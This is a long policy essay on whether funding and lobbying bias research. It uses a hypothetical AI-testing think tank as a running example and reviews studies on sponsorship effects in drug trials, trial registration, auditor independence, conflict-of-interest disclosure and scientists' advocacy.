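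The idea has some support in the industry. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic calls in its policy framework for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping around for evaluators. Fathom campaigns for independent verification.

Developers with the most to hide would have little reason to join a clearinghouse with opt-in fees. The clearinghouse would also depend on its government overseer, and Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A proposal for a similar fund in Tech Policy Press also calls for ordinary safeguards, describing profession-wide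 rules and strong governance as "equally indispensable."

Pooling would be harder for policy research than for audits. An auditor's task is fairly well defined, but someone has to choose which policy questions to study, and whoever ran the pool would have much of the power that a large foundation has now. Several pools with different managers would be safer than one. The Health Effects Institute avoids this problem by having opposing sponsors and outside committees. No pool would remove Lindenfield's own wish to see its bill pass.

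### The case for open advocacy

Supporters of open advocacy complain that the safeguards separate research from politics too strictly. If a rule against taking positions stops Lindenfield's researcher from speaking to a committee before it votes on the testing bill, the developers' lobbyists can explain her findings to the committee instead. They will probably start with the 37 models in which testers found no new serious fault.

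In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes findings without regard to their use, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice. An honest broker sets out a range of choices and their likely consequences, and leaves the decision to others.

Lindenfield would be acting as an issue advocate if it told senators to pass the testing bill, and as an honest broker if it compared mandatory testing with voluntary testing, making developers liable for harm, and doing nothing. Pielke considered both roles legitimate and thought honest brokering usually took a group of people with different views, which is close to how the National Academies choose their committees. He worried most about "stealth" advocates, who claim to be reporting only the science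 while steering people toward the choice they prefer.

Pielke wanted more honest brokers, so he only partly agrees with people who want researchers to campaign. But they can still use his warning. If an organization gains credibility by calling itself neutral, its staff have a reason to hide their aims.

The New York Times investigation contains a possible example. General Atomics, a drone maker that wanted looser export rules, gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tens of thousands of dollars toward a study of drone policy. CSIS held closed meetings with officials and invited a lobbyist for the company. After CSIS published the report in 2014, its lead author told a State Department official that he had come out strongly for exports, and sought meetings with defense officials and congressional staff to promote the report's recommendations. CSIS's chief executive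 said, "We do not lobby." That may well be legally correct, since the tax rules generally don't count pressing an agency to change its policy as lobbying. But an official would have understood the report better if CSIS had presented it as an argument for exports.

### Can research be free of values?

Philosophers of science have given supporters of open advocacy a deeper argument. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. That decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.

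Heather Douglas developed the argument in 2000 using a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers over about a dozen years and disagreed about how many showed tumors. The last set, which the paper industry sponsored, counted the fewest. Some slides were borderline, so even a pathologist with no sponsor had to choose which error to risk. Calling a borderline slide cancerous could lead to needless regulation, and calling it harmless could leave people exposed to dioxin.

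The same goes for a borderline "serious" fault in Lindenfield's study. Supporters of open advocacy say that if no researcher can avoid such judgments, announcing one's aims is more honest than claiming to have none.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. Lindenfield could do something similar by publishing its count under both a strict definition and a loose one. That would help, though no team can report results for every combination of choices it might have made.

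Douglas also argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never replace evidence, a limit that supporters of open advocacy sometimes overlook. A researcher may accept less proof of a fault because missing one would be dangerous, but she may not conclude that testing works because she wants a bill to pass. Firewalls are meant to enforce that limit, so Douglas's argument weakens claims of perfect neutrality more than it weakens the case for firewalls.

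The objection that safeguards silence researchers also applies to some safeguards much more than others. A ban on taking positions keeps researchers out of the debate, but a rule against lobbyists supervising them, or a separate board, would still let them tell a committee what they think.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system with independent audits. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides in about two years. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

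CAIP's executive director estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, a good paper has little chance of reaching her unless someone brings it to her office and turns it into bill language. Yet CAIP's former staff estimate that AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, and that advocacy gets less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety. The 3% figure is a rough guess from published grants, and the true share could be several times higher.

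They put much of the blame on funders, who employ far more academic researchers than advocacy experts and prefer projects with quick, visible results. Tax law adds to the problem because donors to a 501(c)(4) get no deduction, and many foundations and workplace giving programs cannot give to one. Legal separation therefore leaves the lobbying side with fewer potential donors.

Funders can reasonably reply that a poor research project usually just wastes money, while clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. CAIP also hired too quickly, lacked some of the technical skills it needed, and lost two members of its founding team early on. People who know the funding world told former staff that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. CAIP could point to three draft bills that congressional offices changed at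 its suggestion, but its former staff admit that they don't really know how much it achieved. Their account is also part of an appeal to donors to fund more advocacy.

Critics of dependence on funders could cite the same events as evidence, because a small number of funders decided whether CAIP would exist, and no firewall or donor list could have changed that.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what researchers owe the public, which no study will resolve, but much of it depends on measurable facts. The argument from critics of dependence holds only if money and other interests still change findings after an organization has adopted safeguards. If good safeguards remove most of that effect within a study, the main remaining problem is which studies get funded, and a donor list may be adequate for everything else.

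A reader who learns about Tarnbrook's money might ignore the note or dismiss the report entirely, but supporters of disclosure assume she will discount the study by a sensible amount. Supporters of open advocacy assume that a senator's aide will still trust a researcher who has asked for the senator's vote. If she doesn't, silence may be justified despite its drawbacks.

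## Whether funding changes findings, and whether safeguards reduce the effect

Most good measurements of sponsors' influence come from medicine. Dozens of trials may test the same drug, and its manufacturer pays for only some of them, so researchers can compare the results of those trials with the results of the others. This comparison is rarely possible in policy research, because few bills are the subject of more than a handful of studies.

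A sponsor's interest can influence a study's question, its result, or the wording of its conclusion. Slanted definitions and withheld studies both change the results that readers see. Whether Lindenfield opens its summary with the three models or with the 37 is a matter of wording. Most research on funding effects can detect only one or two of these kinds of influence.

### The results of drug trials

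The broadest survey is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an international network that pools the findings of medical studies. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

They reported the differences as relative risks, meaning the rate in one group divided by the rate in another. If 67 of 100 sponsored studies favor a drug and 50 of 100 other studies do, the relative risk is 0.67 divided by 0.50, or 1.34. A value of 1 means no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common an outcome is, since rates of 4 in 100 and 3 in 100 give nearly the same figure.

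The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if the rate among the other studies were 50 in 100.

| What the papers compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Sponsored studies per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | About 64 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | About 69 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 67 |
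| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | About 42 |

A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for harms includes 1, so those papers can't show whether sponsorship makes a difference there. The last row, based on only six papers, looks only at wording and suggests that sponsored studies more often draw conclusions their own results don't support.

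Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the studies assigned patients to treatments or tracked them afterward, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping participants from knowing who was getting which treatment. This is discouraging for publication review, because a reviewer using the usual checklist would have found little to object to.

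The comparison has a weakness, though, because a company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work, or test its drugs against weak alternatives. Its trials would then look better even if everyone ran them honestly.

Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives. For example, Effexor, an antidepressant made by the drug company Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial.

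Oostrom then found that differences in dose, trial length and the kinds of patients enrolled explained only about 4% of the effect, although that estimate is imprecise. Selective publication explained much more. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, and there was little sign of this among other trials. When Oostrom simulated adding the missing trials, the effect shrank by about half under one assumption about how many there were and by about 90% under another.

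The published trials could therefore all be sound and still mislead a doctor who read every one. Withholding Lindenfield's memo about the bill's size threshold would mislead a legislative aide in the same way.

In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a sponsor's money matters if the sponsor has no control. They combined studies covering 2,725 trials, comparing trials that addressed the same medical question. Overall, they found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's apparent benefit. But in the studies that looked at the risk of a funder influencing a trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting, trials at high risk exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average (confidence interval 3% to 21%).

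This supports the idea behind firewalls, that control over the work matters more than the source of the money, but the question is far from settled. The finding comes from comparing one set of studies with another, and Nejstgaard and colleagues called for confirmation. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project with 4,936 trials. That project has produced a preliminary estimate that commercial funding by itself is associated with effects about 10% larger.

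### Conclusions that outrun the evidence

Review articles are good for studying wording because their authors mostly interpret other people's results. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Reviews by authors with industry ties were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion, a relative risk far higher than any in the Cochrane survey.

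Neither a review's quality nor its peer-review status explained the difference. Barnes and Bero couldn't tell whether the industry had changed authors' minds or picked ones who already doubted the danger. Tobacco is also an extreme case, so there is little reason to expect a ratio of 7 from an ordinary think tank donor. The tobacco companies' internal documents show that their lawyers helped decide what science to pursue, and that the companies kept unfavorable research by their own scientists from becoming public.

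Industry-sponsored studies can measure smaller benefits than other studies but draw favorable conclusions more often, as in research on statins, which lower cholesterol. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled experiments on animals. The studies without industry money found larger benefits, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. The difference in conclusions could be chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two proportions runs from 0.99 to 1.60, which includes 1, or no difference. One possible explanation for the pattern is that a company needs accurate animal data to decide whether to pay for human trials but still prefers a favorable summary.

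In Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether authors' financial conflicts affect a review's results, but they advised readers to be skeptical of the conclusions when a review's authors have such conflicts.

### The choice of question

None of the studies so far can detect questions that researchers never studied. In a 2018 review of 36 studies from several fields, Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for evidence that sponsors influence which questions get studied. Nineteen of the studies compared the topics that industry and other sponsors paid for, and showed that industry tends to favor research on products and activities it can sell. Seven used internal company documents, some of which described efforts to steer whole fields toward topics that supported an industry's legal or policy position. The other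 ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could affect their priorities.

According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the projects that food companies sponsored concerned lack of exercise as a health risk, and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if every one of the exercise studies is correct, a legislator who relied on this research would hear much more about exercise than about food.

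These studies can't establish what researchers would have worked on with different funding. A company might fund exercise research because the scientists who apply already study exercise. Fabbri and colleagues found a pattern in research topics but didn't try to estimate a single effect size.

Recent work on technology companies also offers more evidence about which topics researchers study and how much attention their work gets than about their results. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Reviewers and editors often had undisclosed ties too. Research with industry ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features, presumably including the system that ranks posts.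 It also got more attention from policymakers and the news media.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that AI papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations and increasingly cite one another. This could mean that the companies crowd out other ideas or that they fund good work. Citation counts don't measure whether a paper's findings favor its funder.

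AI research may also be harder to check than drug research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control much of the data that outsiders need to study their products. Independent researchers can buy Prozac and run their own trial, but they can't see how a technology company's users behave unless the company lets them.

### Registering a study before the results are in

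Trial registration is the safeguard with the most evidence behind it. Researchers enter a trial in a public registry and name its primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. This makes it harder to choose the measure with the most favorable result later.

Researchers may be strongly tempted to report only the outcomes that look significant. If a treatment does nothing and they test ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

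Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government agency, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on.

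Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome, the success rate might have stayed close to its earlier level.

This before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the change around 2000, because other things changed at the same time and there were no unregistered trials after 2000 to compare with. Routine heart care was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The agency had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledged that their design couldn't prove cause, but they could rule out some explanations, such as tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used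 a placebo in both periods.

Their list of trials suggests another reason for caution, because 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened in February 2000. Researchers must have registered those trials partway through, so registration can't have shaped how the trials began, though it could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

The heart trials also provide little evidence about sponsors in particular. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those found no benefit. Many of the earlier trials didn't report whether they had company support, so Kaplan and Irvin couldn't measure whether registration had weakened its influence. They may instead have measured the effect of researchers' own hopes for a positive result, which resembles Lindenfield's situation more than drug company funding does.

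Medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005, and Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect in psychiatric trials then fell from about 0.22 standard deviations to about 0.07. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a 2007 law on reporting results may have contributed to the drop. But registered trials also had a smaller sponsorship effect than unregistered ones.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, compared registered and unregistered drug trials. The results of unregistered trials bunched just past the 5% threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if researchers adjusted their analyses or withheld results that narrowly missed it. Registered trials showed no such bunching. Researchers who chose to register may have been more careful to begin with, but this comparison doesn't depend on what else changed around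 2000.

A trial registry helps only if someone compares its entries with the published papers, because results can be missing and researchers can change the primary outcome. Oostrom could find results for only 23% of 163 registered antidepressant trials. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that researchers changed the primary outcome in many registered trials after the listed start and completion dates, and links such changes to statistically significant results.

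Publishing a trial's protocol may not be enough to keep funding from influencing its findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry sponsors. Results favored the sponsor in 90% of the trials that made their full protocol available and 84% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Trials with exciting results get cited more, so both percentages are probably higher than they would be across all industry-sponsored trials.

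Policy groups could adopt registration at little expense. Before looking at any data, Lindenfield could publish its definition of a "serious" fault, its list of 40 models and a promise to report the outcome. The registry would then show that the results in the memo had not been reported. Registration would not make Lindenfield study the costs of testing, because it does not affect who chooses the research question.

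### Who controls the work

The evidence on organizational safeguards is much more limited. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis is a single case, and the studies of the National Academies' committees counted members' financial ties but did not test whether those ties affected the committees' reports.

*Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996), also by Barnes and Bero, compared two ways of choosing projects at the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies created in 1988. Scientists reviewed and selected some of the projects, while tobacco executives awarded others directly. The paper found that the executives' projects were more likely to concern passive smoking, to support the industry's position and to be used in the industry's arguments against regulation.

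That doesn't prove that scientific review removed bias, because executives could have sent the projects they cared about through the route they controlled and left the harmless ones to the scientists. Barnes and Bero suspected that the reviewed projects were partly meant to make the center look respectable. A group with a strict firewall around half its research could mislead readers about the other half in the same way.

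The closest test of an internal firewall comes from investment banks whose analysts praised the shares of companies the banks wanted as clients. To see whether analysts rated their own bank's clients more favorably, Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller compared each analyst's recommendation with the median recommendation for the same stock between 1998 and 2009.

New industry-wide rules on separating research from banking applied to all banks, but only 12 also faced sanctions under the settlement that began in 2003, so the two groups could be compared. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) reported that bias toward clients fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks. It remained strong at the other banks, where the researchers judged the industry-wide rules largely ineffective.

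The bias that remained at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Newer analysts showed none, and the bias had disappeared by the end of the period. Larocque and her colleagues took this as a sign of changes in culture, hiring or training.

This study is unusually relevant to campaigning groups because the pressure came from the employer's other business rather than an outside funder. It suggests that a written firewall does little unless there are penalties for breaking it. But the study can't separate the effect of the settlement's restrictions from that of being investigated and fined, and no regulator will fine Lindenfield for letting a lobbyist edit a report. Even at the banks, the problem didn't entirely go away. In 2014 FINRA fined ten firms, including several of the original 12, for using analysts to win work on a planned share sale by Toys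 "R" Us.

### An experiment with auditors

The strongest evidence that independence can change what people report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were otherwise respectable. Auditors needed qualifications and regular recertification, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports.

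*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's regulator on 473 plants. They randomly put half the plants in each region under a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

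Under the old system, in which plants paid their auditors, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit. The new system, in which plants did not pay them, cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

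Random assignment makes this result much more convincing than a before-and-after comparison would be. The experiment is also the best support for the proposal to have a clearinghouse assign auditors to AI developers. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't separate the effect of independence from the effects of the surprise checks and the better pay. Smokestack readings are also easier to check than a policy report, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney.

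### How to test a firewall between research and lobbying

These studies mostly concern outside funders, and the banks and auditors had commercial motives. None tests a firewall between a group's research and its own lobbying, or compares think tanks that have independence rules with similar ones that don't. Campaigners in general have received less scrutiny than companies. A European Environment Agency chapter on the tobacco industry gives two reasons why industry examples dominate. Companies can better afford to sponsor and attack research on a large scale, and some of their activities have come to light through their documents.

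A direct test could borrow its design from the Gujarat experiment. Researchers would recruit several dozen groups that both study policy and lobby, then randomly choose half to adopt a firewall for two years. Their lobbyists would not see drafts, comment on researchers' pay or influence release dates. The other groups would adopt the firewall afterward, which would give them a reason to take part.

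The harder problem is deciding what counts as bias. If the firewalled groups published fewer findings that helped their campaigns, they might have become more accurate or merely more timid. The experiment would therefore need an independent team to reanalyze the data from a random sample of reports without knowing which bill each group supported. It would measure bias by how far the published estimate differed from the team's in the direction that helped the group's campaign.

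The other two routes need separate measures. To check the wording, readers who had seen only the results could judge whether the summary matched them. To check the choice of question, each group could start the year by listing the studies it was considering, and an outside panel could rank them by their value to legislators. Comparing the ranking with what was studied would show whether the firewall had made the groups more likely to pursue inconvenient questions. The groups would register every study on its first day so that abandoned ones would count.

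The experiment would be hard to make large enough. Suppose that 67% of reports favor the group's bill without a firewall and 50% do with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 130 reports with a firewall and 130 without. In practice it would need more, because reports from the same group tend to resemble each other. Groups with the least to hide would probably also be the most likely to volunteer.

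A smaller experiment could give researchers at campaigning groups the same data, perhaps Lindenfield's results for 40 models, and ask each to write a short report. Half would expect their campaign director to review the draft, and the other half would expect an outside statistician to review it. This would take weeks and would isolate the effect of one part of a firewall, but it couldn't reproduce the effect of working for years beside people who want the bill to pass.

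A third option is to score past reports from think tanks that moved their lobbying into a sister organization, before and after the change, and compare them with reports from think tanks that didn't. Unlike a simple before-and-after study, this would show how reports changed over the same period at think tanks that didn't make the move. The results could still mislead, because groups choose when to separate, and many do so just as they are about to lobby harder.

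## How readers respond to disclosure and to researchers who advocate

No one has yet tested a firewall between research and lobbying, so readers have to provide much of the protection against bias themselves. Researchers have tested whether students, doctors and journal reviewers discount advice from people with conflicts of interest by about the right amount, and the results are mostly discouraging.

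### The jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students play a game with six jars of coins. Guessers saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess at its value. Advisers could examine each jar up close and knew it held between $10 and $30. Before each guess, the guesser read an adviser's written suggestion.

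Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more the further the guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Some of their guessers did not know this. Others read, in large bold type directly under the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed. All the advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, which let the researchers measure how much each one exaggerated.

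The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Advisers paid for accuracy | Advisers paid for high guesses, no note | Advisers paid for high guesses, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

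The note made the advice worse. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed without the note, and $7.10 more with it. Guessers who read the note trusted the advice less. Their average guess was about $6 below the average suggestion, compared with a little over $3 for guessers without it. But the suggestions had risen by $4, so the guessers' extra caution didn't make up for the extra exaggeration.

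Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, and the inflated advice happened to cancel that out, so the average guess in the last column is almost exactly right. Individual guesses were further off with the note than without it, and guessers earned less, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the exaggeration, and later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both. An adviser who expects the guesser to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. The adviser may also feel less guilty about inflating it because the guesser has been warned. A Lindenfield author might likewise feel freer to choose the bolder of two summaries once Tarnbrook's name is on the first page.

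To correct the advice properly, guessers needed to know how much the money had biased this particular adviser. They also had to ignore a number they had just read, which people do badly. Cain's dissertation, which shares the paper's title, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a test in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the figures.

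Guessers in the coin game knew so little that they could hardly judge the advice they received, so Cain reported a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Guessers had photographs and detailed descriptions, and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time the guessers discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate, but disclosure still affected both sides' earnings much as it had in the coin game.

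### When disclosure works better

In other experiments, disclosure has reduced bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), a review of the dispute, describes three examples. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when advisers could build a reputation and guessers learned how good past advice had been. Church and Kuang found it when guessers could punish bad advice. Sah found it when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first, as in medicine.

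Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, so a suggestion outside it was plainly a lie, and the guesser often found out after the round. In the coin game, the range was wide enough for an adviser to be honestly mistaken. Cain has an obvious stake in defending the original result, but the distinction is fair.

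Lindenfield falls between the two. It publishes regularly and has a reputation to lose, as in the experiments where disclosure helped. But an aide will probably never learn the true rate of serious faults, and a slanted definition is much easier to defend than a false number. Disclosure may therefore do more to discourage fabrication, which is rare, than to discourage the small favorable choices that worry critics of campaigning groups.

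Disclosing an interest in person can also make advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide away from the adviser. An aide has that privacy when she reads a report at her desk, but not when the author mentions the funder in a meeting.

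Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of laws that make drug companies report their payments to doctors. In Massachusetts, such a law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The federal law barely changed average payments, and companies afterwards paid more money to fewer doctors.

### Doctors who discount

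In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a test of readers closer to Lindenfield's. They gave 269 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that each doctor read three summaries, which varied at random in the trial's rigor and funder. The funder was a large drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or unnamed.

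The doctors recognized good methods and preferred drugs from the more rigorous trials, but they rated trials lower when a company had funded them. MDedge, a medical news site, put the drop in willingness to prescribe at 32% compared with trials that named no funder. That figure is a drop in odds, so if half the doctors would have prescribed a drug when the summary named no funder, about 40% would have done so when it named a company. Company funding cut the odds by about half compared with NIH funding.

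Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors had downgraded high-quality and low-quality trials to a similar degree. This concerned the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. If aides treated Tarnbrook's money the same way, Lindenfield could hire outside statisticians and publish its data, and the aides would still discount its research just as much.

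It isn't clear that the doctors overreacted, though, because nobody knows how much they should have discounted the results for sponsorship. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study, pointed out that a sponsor can slant a trial in ways that a summary may not show. Even a full report may not help, since much of the sponsorship effect in the psychiatric trials Oostrom studied came from unpublished results.

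### Reviewers who don't

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment at a journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 real manuscripts. The journal does not normally show reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. For the trial, an automated system emailed them to about half the reviewers of each paper, so the researchers could compare scores for the same paper with and without them.

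The declarations had no detectable effect. On a five-point scale, reviewers who saw them gave papers an average of 2.74, and reviewers who didn't gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. The confidence interval for that difference ran from a drop of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.26, which rules out a large penalty. Editors had said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper.

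In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the email remembered the information in it. Most reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. They were fairly confident that they knew how a disclosure should affect their review, but less confident that a typical reviewer would know.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why doctors reacted and reviewers didn't. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. They also read three summaries with different funders, which drew attention to the contrast. John and colleagues note that an earlier experiment showed doctors only one summary each, to make its purpose less obvious, and found no effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial among Dutch psychiatrists, also found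 no effect of company funding on how credible they thought a drug trial was. The psychiatrists' general views of the industry did not carry over to their judgment of the trial.

The doctors also had little to go on except the summary and the funder's name, while the reviewers had a full manuscript to judge. The doctors could easily guess the direction of any bias, because a drug company wants its drug to look good. Only 115 of the 525 conflicted manuscripts reported commercial funding. Many of the others listed grants from governments, universities or nonprofits, and a reviewer can't tell from those which way the authors might lean. But even for the papers with commercial funding, the declarations made no clear difference to the scores, though there were too few of these papers to rule out a modest effect.

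The journal also hadn't told reviewers how to respond to a disclosed conflict. A reviewer who learns that an author consults for a device maker could recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for another opinion. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor, who worked on the trial, said in Lab Manager's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* that even experienced reviewers usually can't describe a specific approach to a conflict.

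### Does advocacy cost researchers trust?

Lindenfield's most important interest is its own campaign. If readers distrust anyone who takes a side, its researchers have a reason to stay quiet no matter what they find.

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether advocacy harms a scientist's credibility by showing American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the sample as 1,235. Each person read one of six versions, which ranged from reporting a finding to urging a particular policy. The results, published in 2017, showed that only the call to build more nuclear power plants hurt Wilson's credibility. A call to limit pollution from coal plants was just as specific and did no measurable harm, so the loss of credibility seems to depend more on which policy a scientist backs than on whether he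 backs one.

Kotcher concluded that climate scientists have considerable room to advocate. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result but warned colleagues not to treat it as permission to say anything they liked. People's reactions to one post by a stranger are also weak evidence of how they would see a scientist who had campaigned for years.

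Later experiments have had mixed results. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who also recommended a mild or a controversial solution. For climate change, recommending a mild solution, such as an education campaign, raised a scientist's credibility, but recommending regulation did not. In another experiment, cited in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individual behavior or public policy needed to change.

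van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version the scientist only explained the effects. In the other he urged readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed to care more. The advocate gained among readers who worried about climate change and lost among those who didn't, though this effect was small. His readers were no more inclined to change their gardens. Few subjects in politics are as harmless as garden tiles, so a mandatory testing bill would probably divide readers more.

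*Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025) surveyed 2,856 Americans about a protest against oil and gas drilling and found that a scientist who took part was no less credible than one who endorsed it. The protest also didn't reduce public support for drilling. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* that, because the comparison was with a scientist who endorsed the protest, the experiment couldn't show whether a scientist loses credibility by getting involved at all.

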